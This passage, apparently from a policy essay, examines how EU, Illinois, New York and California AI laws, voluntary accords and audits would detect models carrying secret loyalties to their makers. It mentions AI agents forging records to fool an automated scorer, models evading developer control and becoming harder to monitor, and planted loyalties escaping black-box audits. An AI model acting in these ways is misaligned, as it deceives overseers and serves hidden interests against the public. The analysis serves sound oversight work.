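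The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, which of these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions concern companies' internal practices, but it is less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company never puts on the European market.

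Neither account of the requests mentions secret loyalties. The Act does ban some manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That ban might cover a chatbot that secretly steers voters, but somebody would have to discover the steering first. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include the credit scoring in the bank example, until December 2027.

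Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 they must publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see whatever she reasonably needs, but the company may make her read it on its premises and restrict her notes. Within 30 days of getting her report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

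The law requires the auditor to check the company's compliance, which is easier than finding out what a model would do. Without running any tests herself, she could report that the company had run every test it promised. If the company's plan promised only black-box tests, full compliance would reveal little about whether the model had secret loyalties.

The Illinois law covers internal use. A company's plan must deal with the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The company must also send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months, though it may propose another reasonable schedule.

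The law is concerned with "catastrophic" risks, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain attacks or crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A model secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive could help him influence an election without doing any of these things. The plan the law requires must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, even by insiders. This could stop an engineer from secretly altering a model to favour someone, but it may not stop a chief executive who can authorise changes himself.

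Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured. It would probably have counted only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. False records meant to fool an automated scorer might meet that test, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they did.

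New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties the act shares with California's 2025 law, including a safety framework, assessments of catastrophic risk and incident reports. The attorney general enforces them. Of New York, California and Illinois, only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York will therefore depend heavily on companies reporting their own problems. An incident during internal use could presumably trigger a report, but none of the duties Cooley lists specifically addresses hidden loyalties.

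A 2025 California law requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies don't have to hire one. Each approved organisation must report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to tell the state what it found.

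The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, and the state can remove those who break the rules, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor under these laws could look for secret loyalties or examine internal use only if the company agreed.

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. These promises have no legal force either. Such evaluators might see more than any of the laws guarantees, including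 internal use and signs of a secret loyalty, but the companies can decide what they see and whom they may tell. OpenAI similarly set the period that METR could examine and kept the right to redact its findings.

### Measures aimed at power itself

These rules are mostly about accidents, weapons and crime. Davidson and colleagues propose measures against people who would use AI to take power, including the leaders of AI companies and governments. They want companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and buy it for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

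If a company publishes rules for how its models should behave, outsiders can at least compare the models' conduct with them. Suppose the mortgage chatbot's maker promises that the chatbot will never favour a seller for undisclosed reasons. An engineer ordered to make it favour the builder can then point to the promise that the order would break. But a company could publish excellent rules for one model while using another internally. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a similar ban on false statements about whose interests a model serves would be more useful against secret loyalties.

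A less obvious drawback of buying from several suppliers is that it raises the chance that at least one of their models carries a secret loyalty. If each model has a 10% chance of carrying one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two suppliers and about 41% with five.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all are disloyal | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
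| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 27% |

A ministry that buys AI systems from three suppliers instead of one is much less likely to have all its systems working for somebody else, but more likely to have at least one that is. Using several suppliers works if the loyal systems would detect and resist the disloyal one, but helps much less if they would do nothing during a coup. The risks also may not be independent, because different companies can train on the same tampered public text.

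Sharing the strongest models with several chosen parties would be safer than making companies sell them, as Cotra proposes, but whoever chooses the parties has a lot of power. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the federal government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Early access helps officials prepare for cyber attacks, but it does little to spread power if the executive branch is the only new party with access while the legislature and courts wait.

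Whistleblowers can report what no inspection of a model would show. Illinois bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

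These protections apply only to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learned that the mortgage chatbot favoured a builder would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections would also be of little use if a chief executive had already replaced his engineers with AI systems loyal to him.

### Can auditors and governments be trusted?

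An auditor who wants a company to hire her again has a reason to go easy on it. Illinois bars her from having a financial interest in the company or accepting payments that depend on her findings. California's SB 813 also bans such payments but lets a company pay for its own assessment at market rates. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they audit it, though the official summary mentions no waiting period afterwards.

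These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its auditor. A state could choose the auditor and charge the company. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so it has a way to collect the money. The state would then need enough expertise to choose well, and auditors might become too eager to please officials rather than the company.

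The Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, doubts that California can choose auditors well. In a letter opposing SB 813, it objected that the bill sets few minimum qualifications and doesn't require applicants to prove that their methods work. It also called the scheme premature because people still disagree about how to audit AI. That criticism has some merit, since the black-box methods auditors use most can miss loyalties planted in a model.

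The group prefers impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which companies can carry out themselves. Such self-assessments may catch honest mistakes but are a poor defence against a chief executive who controls the assessors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the California laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer mandatory assessments at the federal level but called the state's laws a step in the right direction.

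Federal oversight could itself be abused, because a government that can inspect a model or delay its release can use that power to seek favours from its maker. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much pressure officials can apply even without such powers. With them, an official might threaten a company with a slow, hostile inspection unless it dropped its limits on using its model for surveillance, and the public would think the inspection was just a safety review.

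Dividing the powers would make this harder. In Illinois, one agency receives the companies' internal-use summaries, but only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and neither answers to the president. A court can also ask for evidence before it upholds a penalty. The Illinois law is weaker against governments. It defines developers as private persons or organisations and excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a president used AI in ways that a compliant legislature had made lawful, an Illinois auditor would have no duty to object.

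### Leaks and weak enforcement

Companies also object that deeper audits could leak their secrets, or even the weights of a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work on the weights without taking a copy. The auditor could try tests on a mock version of the model and then send them to the company's computers, or could work in a secure room at the company's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites, and to the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors.

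They concede that a clever auditor could reconstruct a model from the results of some requests, so companies would need a way to challenge particular requests. But employees may pose a greater risk, since rival companies regularly recruit them. This is a good reply to the objection about audits, but it doesn't answer the objection to sharing strong models widely, because someone can misuse a powerful model without seeing its weights.

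The objection that nobody enforces the rules is harder to dismiss. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter that criticizes the most demanding duties for depending on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

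The American fines are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois, like New York, can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would cost the same company $600 million.

The Commission started quickly, sending its first requests within a month, though Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they had the mild title "Simple request for information". Even California's voluntary system may put some pressure on companies, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can take into account that the company had an audit that met the state's standards. The Business Software Alliance complains that this could push companies to buy audits in self-defence, though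 supporters of the law might well count that as a success.

Losing access to the European market could hurt a large company more than any of these fines. But the Commission may find it harder to ban a model as more banks, hospitals and ministries depend on it, because a ban would hurt them too.
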